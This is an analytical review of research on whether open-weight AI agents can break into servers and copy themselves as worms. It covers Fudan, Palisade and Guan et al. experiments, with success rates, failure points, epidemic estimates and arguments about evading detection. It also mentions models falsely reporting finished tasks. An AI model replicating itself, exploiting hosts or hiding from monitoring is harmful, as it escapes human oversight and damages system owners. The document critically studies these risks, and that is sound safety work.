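The success rate per attempt, $p$, equals $q/3$ if every penetrated server was penetrated in only one of the three attempts, and $q$ if every one was penetrated in all three. For Qwen3-32B on the busier servers, this puts $p$ between 5.8% and 17.3%. Even 5.8% is more than 3,000 times Slammer's success rate per probe, though Slammer probed random addresses and Qwen3-32B was given a target that existed.

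The rates are also less precise than 300 servers would suggest. Ten servers shared each flaw, and a model that could exploit a flaw on one server could often exploit it on the others, so the sample is closer to 30 separate tests than 300.

The study tests how well models choose attacks more than how well they invent them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for instance, exploited a flaw that became public after its training data ended, because the toolkit already had an attack for it. The researchers attributed 46% of all failures to limits of the tools and 42% to models using the tools wrongly. A program that works this way would still need someone to supply the attacks. It would be more flexible than Mirai, but it would not yet work out its own attacks, as the worm Guan and colleagues have in mind would.

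All three smaller models are old by now; the newest, Qwen3-32B, came out in April 2025. Current small models would very likely do better on the same servers, because success correlates with general ability and García-Carrasco and colleagues found that newer Qwen generations did better than older ones. How much better is unknown, since the study includes no model from 2026.

### AISLE's claim that small models are enough

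In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners because the model could find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploited them. AISLE, a security company, responded that much cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models AISLE tested detected the FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had showcased. One of them had only 3.6B active parameters, the parameters used to compute each word. On a basic security reasoning task, small open models beat most models from the leading laboratories.

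AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it runs its own system for finding and fixing flaws, and that system is worth more if the choice of model matters less. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort, the company's chief scientist, credits the system with finding more than 200 publicly catalogued flaws using widely available models or ones derived from open models. The catalogue entries are real evidence that a model needn't be the best in the world to find flaws, but they don't show that a small one could do it alone.

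The main objection to the FreeBSD result is that AISLE had shown the models where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the models received the relevant parts of the code, a description of the kind of flaw to look for, and hints. In the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter adds that the models raised many false alarms. They reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 cases where there was none, as well as in all 18 where there was one.

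Those two numbers determine how much an alarm is worth:

$$\frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{flaw})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no flaw})} = \frac{18/18}{12/18} = 1.5$$

An alarm raises the odds of a flaw by only 50%. If one function in a thousand had a serious flaw (an invented figure), a model with these error rates that read 1,000 functions would raise one correct alarm and about 666 false ones, and somebody would have to check them all. AISLE's result is good evidence that a small model can recognise a flaw when someone points to it, which fits what García-Carrasco and colleagues saw in their runs. It is weak evidence that a small model could find the flaw unaided, and it doesn't show that one could use the flaw to break in.

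Mythos Preview's abilities are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that several companies praised the model after using it, but that their praise doesn't show it is far better at detecting flaws than earlier models, because those might have done some of the same work.

### From test networks to the open Internet

Every server in the Fudan study had a usable flaw. Most computers on the Internet presumably don't have one that a given agent can use, so its success rate there would be proportionally lower. If one reachable server in 100 had such a flaw (again an invented figure), a model that penetrated 17.3% of flawed servers would get into about one in 580 of all servers, with up to three attempts at each. Only some of those would have the hardware to run a copy. But a worm doesn't need to get into any particular computer, and there were enough unpatched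 ones for Conficker to spread.

The best closed models no longer depend on planted flaws. AISI's designers put no deliberate route into Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still found some. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start. None of these works reports a comparable result for a small model.

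Published solutions are another reason to be careful with test scores. *Big Enough to Break Out* warns that walkthroughs for its practice machines may be in the models' training data, so a success doesn't prove that the agent reasoned its way in. This matters less for assessing a worm than for measuring reasoning, because known flaws in real software also have public descriptions, and a remembered attack works as well as a new one on a machine that still has the flaw.

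None of these ranges was actively defended. AISI's don't penalize an agent for setting off alerts, and the Fudan servers had none of the decoy machines that real networks use to catch intruders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that this is a serious omission. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of the company's simulated network attacks, but it scored only 52% on tasks that tested whether it could evade detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. Small models would probably do worse on both counts.

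*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI agents and ten professionals on a university's live network of about 8,000 hosts, with permission. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and finished ahead of nine of the ten professionals. About 18% of its reports were wrong. Nobody had planted the flaws, so this is better evidence about real computers than any test on a range. However, the experiment measured how well agents find flaws, not how many hosts they could take over and use.

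Even there, the researchers decided which network the agent would search. The Fudan agents received an address, and an agent in The Last Ones starts inside the network it has to attack. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentCyberRange* that public tests with several hosts are scarce. Hardly anyone has tested at scale whether an agent could find suitable hosts by itself. The experiments above give some idea of $p_{\text{break in}}$ for a server already chosen, but no estimate of $p_{\text{find}}$.

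## Can an open model break in and start a working copy of itself?

An agent that has broken into a server still has to start a working copy of itself there. This step needs no hacking, so researchers studied it on its own before anyone combined it with a break-in. They gave an agent access to a second machine and asked it to copy itself there.

### Copying with the access supplied

In the first of these studies, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University built one agent on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and another on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The Llama agent made a live, separate copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the Qwen agent did so in 90%. The researchers began with two networked machines that had mid-range GPUs and ran compressed versions of the models. Once they saw a copy running independently on the second machine,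 they moved the work, for safety, to a single isolated computer with eight data-centre GPUs.

The same group then tested 32 models with 1.7B to 123B parameters, ten times each, in a larger study called *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The experiment used containers, which are closed compartments on one server that behave like separate computers. The researchers ran the agent in one container, told it to copy itself into a second, and gave it the ID and password it needed to request the second container. It then had to transfer its weights and harness and start both the model and the harness. A trial succeeded only if both programs ran in the second container and the copy answered a greeting from a tester. Models above 30B had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

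Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in seven of its ten trials, as many as a Mistral model nearly four times its size. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in three. Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Success correlated with general ability (0.69), and no model that scored below 39 on LiveBench, a broad test of ability, made a working copy.

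These results seemed to contradict OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported that their own, stronger models could complete only a few of the sub-tasks involved. Pan and colleagues think those tests failed to bring out what the models could do. They add that the companies published too little about their harnesses for anyone to check.

The Fudan studies are reasonable evidence about $p_{\text{start}}$, the chance of starting a copy on a machine that the agent already controls, but no evidence about getting control. In the 2025 study the agent had the password, and its own folder contained a ready-made script for starting the model. It still had to move a folder to another machine, install some software and start two programs, which any model that is competent at a command line might be expected to do. The common objection that the task was close to copying files is therefore mostly right.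 However, the researchers had deliberately left some required software off the installation list, so the agents had to notice what was missing. Some agents also succeeded in harsher versions of the task, where the second machine lacked tools, disk space or full network access, as a hijacked server easily could.

A later benchmark, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), used easier tasks still. It gave eight models five tasks each, and they passed 26 of the 40. In the easiest task, the agent duplicates its own code within its current folder, and in the most distant one it copies the code into a neighbouring container. The containers had about one gigabyte of disk space, too little for any of the models' weights, so no agent copied a whole model. The benchmark's overall score is a poor guide to ability because it rewards speed and economy. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and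 came last, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first.

### Scoring the steps one by one

UK AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, covers much more of the problem than the Fudan studies but scores each part separately. It has 20 task families across its four domains. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families and above 50% on the hardest form of nine.

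Those scores are less impressive than they look, because they count the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance $p$ of success, a score of 50% requires only

$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 6.7\%$$

Making ten attempts at one step may be practical, but an agent that needs ten attempts at every step will take much longer, and some failures can't be undone.

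The models did best on tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a server from a cloud company. They did badly at passing identity checks, stealing weights past realistic defences, and setting up agents that keep running. Only the last of these matters for an open model on hijacked machines. One family of tasks requires the agent to deploy copies across a network, then checks whether a copy can do the same. This is close to what a worm must do, and UK AISI lists it among the tasks in the domains where models struggled.

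Some failures had little to do with skill. Models reported finishing tasks they had never started, or identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue. UK AISI concluded that the models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

Air and colleagues report that the institute's measurements of self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. If the 60% is an average over separate tasks, as RepliBench's design suggests, the success rate for the whole process would be much lower. For example, four independent steps that each succeed 60% of the time would all succeed in only 13% of attempts.

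### The Palisade experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published an experiment that combined the break-in and the copying in one run. They believe they were the first to do this.

A standard run used two containers on a server with GPUs. One held the agent, and the other ran a small web application in which the researchers had planted a single flaw. The agent received one prompt, which named the target but not the flaw and told the agent to break in, obtain login details for the machine and install a copy of the model and harness there. With the open models, the agent that broke in handed the second half of the job to a fresh agent, called a sub-agent, and no person helped.

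The open models were four versions of Qwen. The three small ones ran on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the 122B model needed two of the newer H100s. Air and colleagues also tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which can't copy their own weights and had to install the 122B Qwen model instead.

A run succeeded if the copy answered a query. The next table gives the main results, first excluding and then including runs in which the model refused the task.

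| Model that attacked | Runs | Refusals | Working copies, without refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| GPT-5.4 (installing Qwen) | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
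| Claude Opus 4.6 (installing Qwen) | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

The relevant column depends on how an outbreak would start. Someone who releases a worm on purpose can first remove an open model's refusals, so the higher rates apply, as long as the removal doesn't damage the model. For an unaltered official release, refusals should count as failures. Refusals are also hard to rely on as a safeguard because they vary so much. The 122B model refused 62% of the runs in the table, none of the 114 runs in a later stage of the experiment, and 78% of the 421 runs in the stage after that.

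The 27B model succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, and a model more than four times its size succeeded in nine of 47. The difference is probably not large enough to support a firm conclusion, since the true success rate could be anywhere from 22% to 47% for the smaller model and from 10% to 33% for the larger one. The two models also used different harnesses. The 27B model tied with GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had a larger model to install and worked without a sub-agent, so the tie doesn't show that they are equally capable.

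Comparisons within a model family are more informative. Qwen3.5-35B never made a copy, while its successor of the same size made four. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in two of 36 runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. Anthropic later ran its own tests. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models under 30B could replicate but struggled to complete the whole process.

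### Where the runs failed

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got through eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. These are the numbers of runs that reached each milestone, excluding refusals.

| Milestone | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 48 | 47 | 25 | 36 |
| Found the web application | 48 | 45 | 25 | 35 |
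| Obtained login details | 28 | 34 | 10 | 35 |
| Logged in to the target | 28 | 31 | 9 | 35 |
| Confirmed full control | 28 | 30 | 9 | 35 |
| Found the model files | 27 | 12 | 0 | 35 |
| Copied the weights | 27 | 9 | 0 | 35 |
| Started the inference software | 16 | 9 | 0 | 34 |
| Copy answered a query | 16 | 9 | 0 | 29 |

The 27B model lost runs at two places. Twenty of the 48 never obtained the login details, and another 11 copied the weights but could not start the model. Splitting its success rate at the moment of full control gives

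$$\underbrace{\frac{28}{48}}_{58\%} \times \underbrace{\frac{16}{28}}_{57\%} = \frac{16}{48} \approx 33\%$$

The first fraction estimates $p_{\text{break in}}$ for these easy targets, and the second estimates $p_{\text{start}}$. For the 122B model, the two fractions are 64% and 30%. It broke in slightly more often than the 27B model, but most of its break-ins did not lead to a working copy, mainly because half of the agents with full control never started a sub-agent. The drop-off was larger for Claude Opus 4, which took full control in all 36 of its runs but copied the weights in only eight.

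Many of these agents failed at the copying, which had looked easy in the Fudan studies. The agents in those studies started with a password and a tidy folder. Here the agent had to do the copying with what it had found during the break-in, and the sub-agent had only the information the first agent passed on.

Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the handover to transfers that were too slow to finish in time and to text that grew too long for the model to take in at once, "rather than capability limits". This distinction matters for judging how clever the model is, but much less for judging a worm, because a small model on a hijacked computer has to work within the same limits on time and text length.

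In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the machine it was attacking from. In a smaller share, it downloaded them from the public website where Alibaba publishes them, without anyone suggesting it. Either way, the finished copy held the full model and no longer needed the machine that made it.

### From one copy to a chain

To test whether a copy could make further copies, the researchers saved the exact state of a target after a successful run, restarted it as the attacker and gave it a new target with a different kind of flaw. The 122B model succeeded in 19% of runs on the first hop, 9% on the second (10 of 114) and 6% on the third (6 of 94, without refusals).

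If each copy gets only one attempt, the chance of a chain of three hops is the product of these rates:

$$0.19 \times 0.09 \times 0.06 \approx 0.001$$

That is about one chain in a thousand. If refusals are counted, the rates are 9 of 124, 10 of 114 and 6 of 421, which lowers the chance to about one in 11,000.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is too low as a forecast for a real worm, because a copy that fails once can try again. If each copy makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 88% at the first hop, 61% at the second and 46% at the third, and about a quarter of chains get through all three. Repeated attempts at the same target are probably not independent, as the CyberGym runs of García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest, so this calculation fits best when the ten targets are different. The reproduction number is $R = n \times s$, so a population whose attempts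 succeed 6% of the time grows if each copy makes at least 17 attempts before somebody removes it. At a 33% success rate, each copy needs slightly more than three.

In another way, the figure is much too high. Every target had an easy flaw, no defences and the right hardware, and the agent knew where it was. The hop rates measure how often an agent succeeds once it has found such a machine, and most attempts on the open Internet would be against machines that don't meet all of those conditions.

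The fall from 19% to 6% came from steps after the break-in. Among runs without refusals, 64% took full control of the target at the first hop, 94% at the second and 96% at the third, so later copies were at least as good at breaking in, though the flaws differed between hops. Of the 90 runs that took full control at the third hop, 29 started a sub-agent and six ended with a copy that answered. Each generation has identical weights but has to work with the files as its predecessor left them, which may explain part of the fall.

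In most of these runs the researchers' software launched the next hop. They also tried a version in which the sub-agent had to launch the next attacker itself, as it would in a real worm. In that version, the 122B model produced a working copy in two of 32 runs, and Qwen3.6-35B in one of 16. Air and colleagues describe these rates as close to the standard version's first-hop rates. That seems generous for the 122B model, whose rate fell from 19% in the standard version to 6%, although two successes in 32 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 20%.

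In one run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across three machines in a row without any help. The researchers rented four virtual machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started the model on the first with one prompt. The other three each had a different kind of security flaw. At every hop, the agent broke into the next machine, took full control, transferred its weights and harness, started the copy and passed on the original prompt. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still running.

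One successful chain doesn't show how often chains succeed, and the 27B model's success rate is known only for the first hop. If it stayed at 33% for all three hops, with one attempt at each, about one chain in 27 would get through, which makes a single success much less surprising than the 122B model's one in a thousand. The researchers also helped the agent by making the same name lead to the next target on each machine, so it never had to search for one.

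Palisade also built a public simulator that extends the measured rates into an epidemic. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that in the simulator Claude Opus 4.6 reached 13,000 copies within twelve hours. Simple compounding gives about the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed, the population grows 1.81-fold each time, and

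$$1.81^{16} \approx 13{,}000$$

The same calculation gives about 100 copies for the 27B model, using its 33% success rate. The simulator assumes an endless supply of vulnerable targets, and Palisade calls the results an upper limit. Even as an upper limit, the Opus result is hard to interpret, because Opus installed copies of Qwen in the experiment. Those copies would attack with Qwen's success rate, so an outbreak that Opus started would soon grow at Qwen's pace.

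### How easy the targets were

Air and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. Each target was a web application they had designed with one simple flaw. The four kinds of flaw they used are common in real software, but the targets lacked the protection that real applications usually have, such as a firewall that filters suspicious requests or software that detects intruders. Each application also held login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely expose. An attacker who gets into a real web application normally has to find another way into the operating system from there.

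The researchers respond that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other work shows hacking skill advancing anyway. It is fair to leave hacking skill to other work, but this means the headline rates shouldn't be used as estimates for real servers. The 27B model's 58% break-in rate is the figure most likely to be lower on real servers.

The later Fudan study, by Luo and colleagues, allows a rough guess at how much. Against real flaws, Qwen3-32B got into 17.3% of the busier servers there, with up to three attempts at each. Putting that figure in place of 58%, and keeping the 57% for the copying, gives

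$$0.173 \times 0.57 \approx 10\%$$

This estimate combines two models and two kinds of target, so it only gives the order of magnitude. It could be too low, because Qwen3-32B is a year older than Qwen3.6-27B, which would probably get into more of the servers. It could also be too high, because getting into a server in the Fudan study meant being able to run commands on it, which may be less than the full control that Palisade's agents had. At a 10% success rate, each copy of a worm would need to make more than ten attempts for the number of copies to grow, all on servers known to have a usable flaw and a suitable GPU.

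The GPU requirement rules out most servers. For the 122B model, the target also needed about 119 gigabytes of free disk space. Palisade's targets met both requirements in every run, so the experiment didn't measure how often a hijacked machine would be unable to run the model. The agents also didn't have to look for their targets.

### What the critics said

Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, concluded from the results that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Landymore quotes him in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

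The same article quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert who had no part in the study. O'Reilly sees value in the research and accepts that it is probably the first demonstration of an AI model using security flaws to copy itself to a new server. But O'Reilly points out that malware has copied itself between machines for decades, and only the use of a language model is new. O'Reilly also says the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", and that the outcome might look far less frightening in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. The model's size is another problem, because somebody would almost certainly notice 100 gigabytes being sent through a company's network after every break-in.

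Other specialists gave similar views in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described the experiment as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks and was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up their existing attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called the result "a worm with a planner attached", but thought the rate of improvement over the past year was new.

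Palisade's researchers concede the point about weak targets. They told The Decoder that hardened defences would stop most attempts at present, but that these barriers won't last, because hacking is one of the skills AI agents are improving at fastest and open models are likely to catch up. They admit that defenders will have better AI too, and leave open which side will gain more. The results within model families fit their expectation of improvement, at least for easy targets. None of the targets was actively defended, so the results don't show how performance would change against ones that are.

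The two sides disagree more directly about size. Air and colleagues agree that a copying agent produces signs a defender could detect, such as large transfers and unusual GPU activity, but they argue that detection may fail in practice for several reasons. The agents moved the weights in different ways from run to run, and the set-up varied between copies, so defenders have no fixed pattern to look for. Large model files and inference software are also routine on machines that do AI work. Finally, making a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion.

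The comparison with ten days is the weakest of these arguments. Ten days is the median for intrusions in general, many of which are quiet, so it is a poor guide to one that moves 119 gigabytes. That transfer takes 16 minutes with exclusive use of a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. As O'Reilly says, it would stand out on an ordinary office network.

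The argument about routine traffic is better, because such a worm can only run on machines with large GPUs, and many of those belong to organisations that move models around every day. O'Reilly is thinking of a company network and Palisade is thinking of a cluster of AI servers, and each is probably right about that setting. Palisade's experiment doesn't show how often a defender would notice, because nobody was defending the targets.

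## Can such a program keep going on the computing power it steals?

Palisade's agents only attacked machines with a GPU big enough to run the model, which most computers lack. Guan and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, designed their worm for mixed networks. Weaker machines get only the harness and rely on captured GPU machines to run the open-weight model. In June 2026 they published the closest public test of whether such a program could sustain itself, in which a prototype spread for a week without human help.

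### A week on a sealed network

The researchers built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on larger real ones. The network included Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and small devices such as a camera and a printer, and it was not connected to the Internet. Every machine had at least one planted weakness. Some were known flaws in particular software, and others were common mistakes, such as an unchanged factory password.

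In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of the worm on one machine, told it nothing about the other hosts and left it alone for seven days. They counted a host as captured only if the agent gained full administrative control. Because the agent sometimes rewrote its own code after failed attempts, they checked the hosts directly as well as its logs.

| Stage | Hosts per run, on average | Share of the 33 hosts |
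|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| New copy started | 20.4 | 62% |

The second share is slightly more than 70% of the network. The figure of 23.1 hosts is 70% of all 33, but a set-up error made one host impossible to exploit in ten of the 15 runs. The paper gives the share as 73.8% of the network, and Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, repeats it as "nearly three-quarters". That percentage is based only on the 31.3 hosts whose flaw the worm had identified.

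Goldman also makes a more serious mistake by writing that the worm set up a permanent presence on nearly two-thirds of the machines. The 62% figure is the share of hosts where a copy started. The researchers deliberately left out features that would help a copy survive restarts or removal, so the test provides little evidence of how long copies would last on maintained machines.

Copies made further copies, for an average of 5.1 generations per run and seven in the two longest runs. Palisade's longest chain had three hops, but each copy in it included the whole model, and none of the copies here did. Runs captured between 12 and 27 hosts.

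### Where the attempts failed

The 15 runs contained 954 attempts on individual hosts. The worm identified the flaw in 785 of them, gained full control in 346 and started a new copy in 306, so the success rate for the whole sequence was

$$\frac{785}{954} \times \frac{346}{785} \times \frac{306}{346} = \frac{306}{954} \approx 32\%$$

Guan and colleagues put the break-in rate at 44%, which is the middle fraction. As a share of all attempts it is 36%.

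Most of the worm's failures came after it had correctly identified the flaw, as in the CyberGym runs of García-Carrasco and colleagues. Of the worm's 439 failures after that point, 288 happened because the model wrote faulty attack code or misused its tools, and 108 because it couldn't find exactly where the flaw was on the host. Another 169 attempts failed before the worm had identified the flaw. In 76 of these, it guessed a common type of web flaw and missed the real one.

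The average also hides large differences between hosts. The worm broke into 15 of the 33 hosts in at least 13 of the 15 runs. It broke into six others in five runs or fewer, although they received nearly a third of all its attempts. Two of those six were breached only once each, after about 50 attempts on each. These results suggest that the worm would nearly always fail to exploit some ordinary, well-documented flaws, although it can target any known flaw in the world's computers, as The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) says.

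The results support the claim that the worm adapts. Once it had identified a weakness, it succeeded about as often against general configuration and coding mistakes (55%) as against catalogued software flaws (52%). The general mistakes differ from host to host, so no single attack written in advance could work against all of them. Access to a standard kit of ready-made attacks also made almost no difference, whereas the agents in the Fudan study of 300 servers depended heavily on such a kit.

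Guan and colleagues didn't run a conventional worm, with a large collection of fixed attacks, on the same network. Such a worm would presumably have captured some of the hosts with catalogued flaws, and much faster, so the experiment doesn't measure how many hosts the AI worm gained by reasoning.

### How fast it spread

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Each target required hundreds of queries to the model, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the worm slower than traditional worms and gives defenders more time.

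Growth was also roughly linear at first, then slowed as only the harder hosts remained. If every new copy had attacked as fast as the first, growth should have started out exponential, like Slammer's. I think the most likely explanation is that computing power was fixed. The researchers supplied about two GPUs' worth for each run, however many copies there were, so ten copies couldn't do ten times the work of one.

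The published figures allow a rough estimate of how long a copy would have to survive. An average run had 64 attempts. If the worm held half the network on the fifth day and 20.4 hosts at the end, its copies spent about 85 days on their hosts in total, which comes to about 0.75 attempts per copy per day. With a success rate of 32%, the reproduction number is above 1 if a copy survives for $d$ days, where

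$$0.75 \times d \times 0.32 > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d > 4.2$$

So copies would need to last a little over four days on average for the population to grow. With more computing power, each copy could make more attempts per day and would not need to last as long.

This time would be longer if fewer hosts were vulnerable. If only one host in ten had a weakness the worm could use, and the worm spent as long on each of the other nine as on the hosts in this experiment, the four days would become six weeks.

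### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the open-weight model came out in 2025. The worm gained full control of these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), well above its 36% average. It can evidently exploit flaws that weren't in the model's training data.

The worm needed a description of the flaw, which the researchers supplied. For two of the three hosts, a single document with public instructions for the attack was enough, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. That rate was above average, perhaps partly because one of those attacks works almost every time when carried out correctly. The result is good evidence that the worm can follow recent instructions, but the researchers say their prototype doesn't find new flaws.

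Goldman reports that the worm could read new security advisories online in real time, but this is a prediction, since the test network had no Internet access. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* more carefully says that the worm could do so in an uncontrolled setting. That seems plausible to me, since the advisories are public and the worm has already done the harder part by turning one into a working attack.

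If the prediction is right, such a worm wouldn't have to wait, as Mirai did, for an operator to add the next flaw.

### Whose processors did the reasoning

The researchers supplied the GPUs in all 15 runs, although the paper's abstract describes a worm powered by stolen computing. The runs were simultaneous and shared one pool of 30 GPUs. Five of the 33 hosts were labelled as GPU machines but had no GPU attached. When the worm captured one, it started a new copy there as it would on any other host, and that copy sent its queries to the pool. Guan and colleagues treat the pool as a stand-in for GPU machines that the worm had captured earlier, outside the network.

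The researchers tested the missing step separately. They attached real GPUs to the same five hosts, gave the agent administrator passwords, and had it install the model and start a copy of itself that used that model. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), which is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 82%. On the same hosts, it started a copy that didn't have its own model in 30 of 32 attempts. The researchers attributed most of the difference to the extra work of getting the model's software to run, where some of Palisade's agents also failed.

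Combining the two experiments gives an idea of how much computing power the worm might have gathered for itself. Across the 15 runs it captured the five GPU hosts 56 times in total. If the model had started on 68.8% of them, an average run would have ended with

$$\frac{56}{15} \times 0.688 \approx 2.6$$

machines running the model. The pool supplied two GPUs per run, so by the end of the week the worm might well have replaced it with stolen ones. But it had the pool from the first hour. A real worm that started from a single GPU would have had to do its early attacks with half as much computing power, and Guan and colleagues accept that their spreading times may be optimistic for this reason.

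Because the 15 runs relied on the pool, they also did not test the claim that the worm has no single point of failure. The design lets a weak machine that loses contact with one GPU host switch to another, but in these runs every copy's queries went through the first machine to reach the pool. If that machine had failed, the whole worm would have stopped.

An experiment would settle the question if it tested whether the worm can capture GPU hosts, start the model on them, and then keep attacking with the model running only on those hosts. Guan and colleagues had the parts for this experiment but not enough GPUs to run them together.

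Such an experiment would also depend on how many GPU hosts the network contained. Five in 33 is generous for an ordinary company, where employees mostly need a computer for documents and email. The researchers argue that suitable GPUs are common. They estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs, most with enough memory for the model, based on its data-centre revenue of about $472 billion over four years and prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million, so their estimate is slightly high but of the right order of magnitude. However, this is a count of chips, and one server often holds eight. Many servers also belong to a few large cloud companies, and a worm can only use those it can reach and break into.

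### Is each new infection free?

Guan and colleagues argue that an adaptive worm would remove a trade-off attackers have faced until now. A skilled team could tailor an attack to one organisation, but this was expensive and only made sense for valuable targets. A traditional worm could infect any number of machines at almost no extra cost, but only those with the particular flaws it was built to exploit. An adaptive worm would tailor its attack to each machine and run on its victims' computing power, so each further infection would cost the attacker nothing. Even a computer with nothing worth stealing on it would become a target.

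The experiment gives an idea of how much the stolen computing power would be worth. Thirty GPUs running for a week provide 5,040 GPU-hours, and the worm made 306 copies:

$$\frac{30 \times 168}{306} \approx 16.5 \text{ GPU-hours per copy}$$

If such a GPU rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), an attacker who paid for everything would spend about $33 per copy, far less than a human expert would charge. In an attack on one company, the attacker therefore saves mainly by using a model instead of a person, and stealing the computing power instead of renting it saves little more.

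Stealing computing power matters much more for a large outbreak. WannaCry, a 2017 worm that encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 300,000 machines. At $33 each, that many copies would cost about $10 million, which few criminals would spend on a worm they might lose control of. Renting thousands of GPUs would also leave payment records with the company that owned them. So the zero-cost claim matters most for the kind of outbreak the experiment couldn't test, one that keeps itself running for a long time on GPUs it has captured.

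Even when the attacker pays nothing for computing power, the worm has a limited supply of it, and time spent on a difficult host leaves less for easier ones. A criminal who uses a hijacked GPU to spread a worm also gives up the money it could earn in other ways. Each new copy came with about two failed attempts, any of which could expose the worm. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* points out that modern security controls could detect such failures.

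The hardest part of a worm attack may come before the worm infects anything. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. They argue that the main obstacle to making one is developing an "elite exploit", an attack that works against widely used software, gives high-level control and spreads without any action by the user. In their small survey, with 17 to 21 respondents per round, security experts and forecasters broadly agreed that this is much harder than the other tasks, often by a factor of ten or more.

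On this view, free computing power removes only a minor part of the cost of a worm like WannaCry. Guan and colleagues would answer that their worm doesn't need an elite exploit, because it uses reused passwords, bad configurations and unpatched flaws. That is a fair reply, but relying on these weaknesses changes which machines the worm can reach. WannaCry could infect any reachable machine that had one very common flaw within seconds. The adaptive worm has to look for a suitable weakness on each host, and may not find one. How far it would spread depends on how many real machines have a weakness it could exploit, which neither study measures.

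### What outsiders made of it

Jamieson O'Reilly, who also commented on Palisade's experiment, told Goldman that AI-driven spread is a real and growing ability. But he said the hosts were deliberately vulnerable, and that a company's monitoring, login barriers and other controls could change the outcome dramatically. Guan and colleagues state the same limits. Every host had a weakness, none ran antivirus or other active defences, and every host could reach every other, which the researchers call a worst case. Their results therefore show how well the worm attacks weak machines, not whether it could find them in a network where most are secure.

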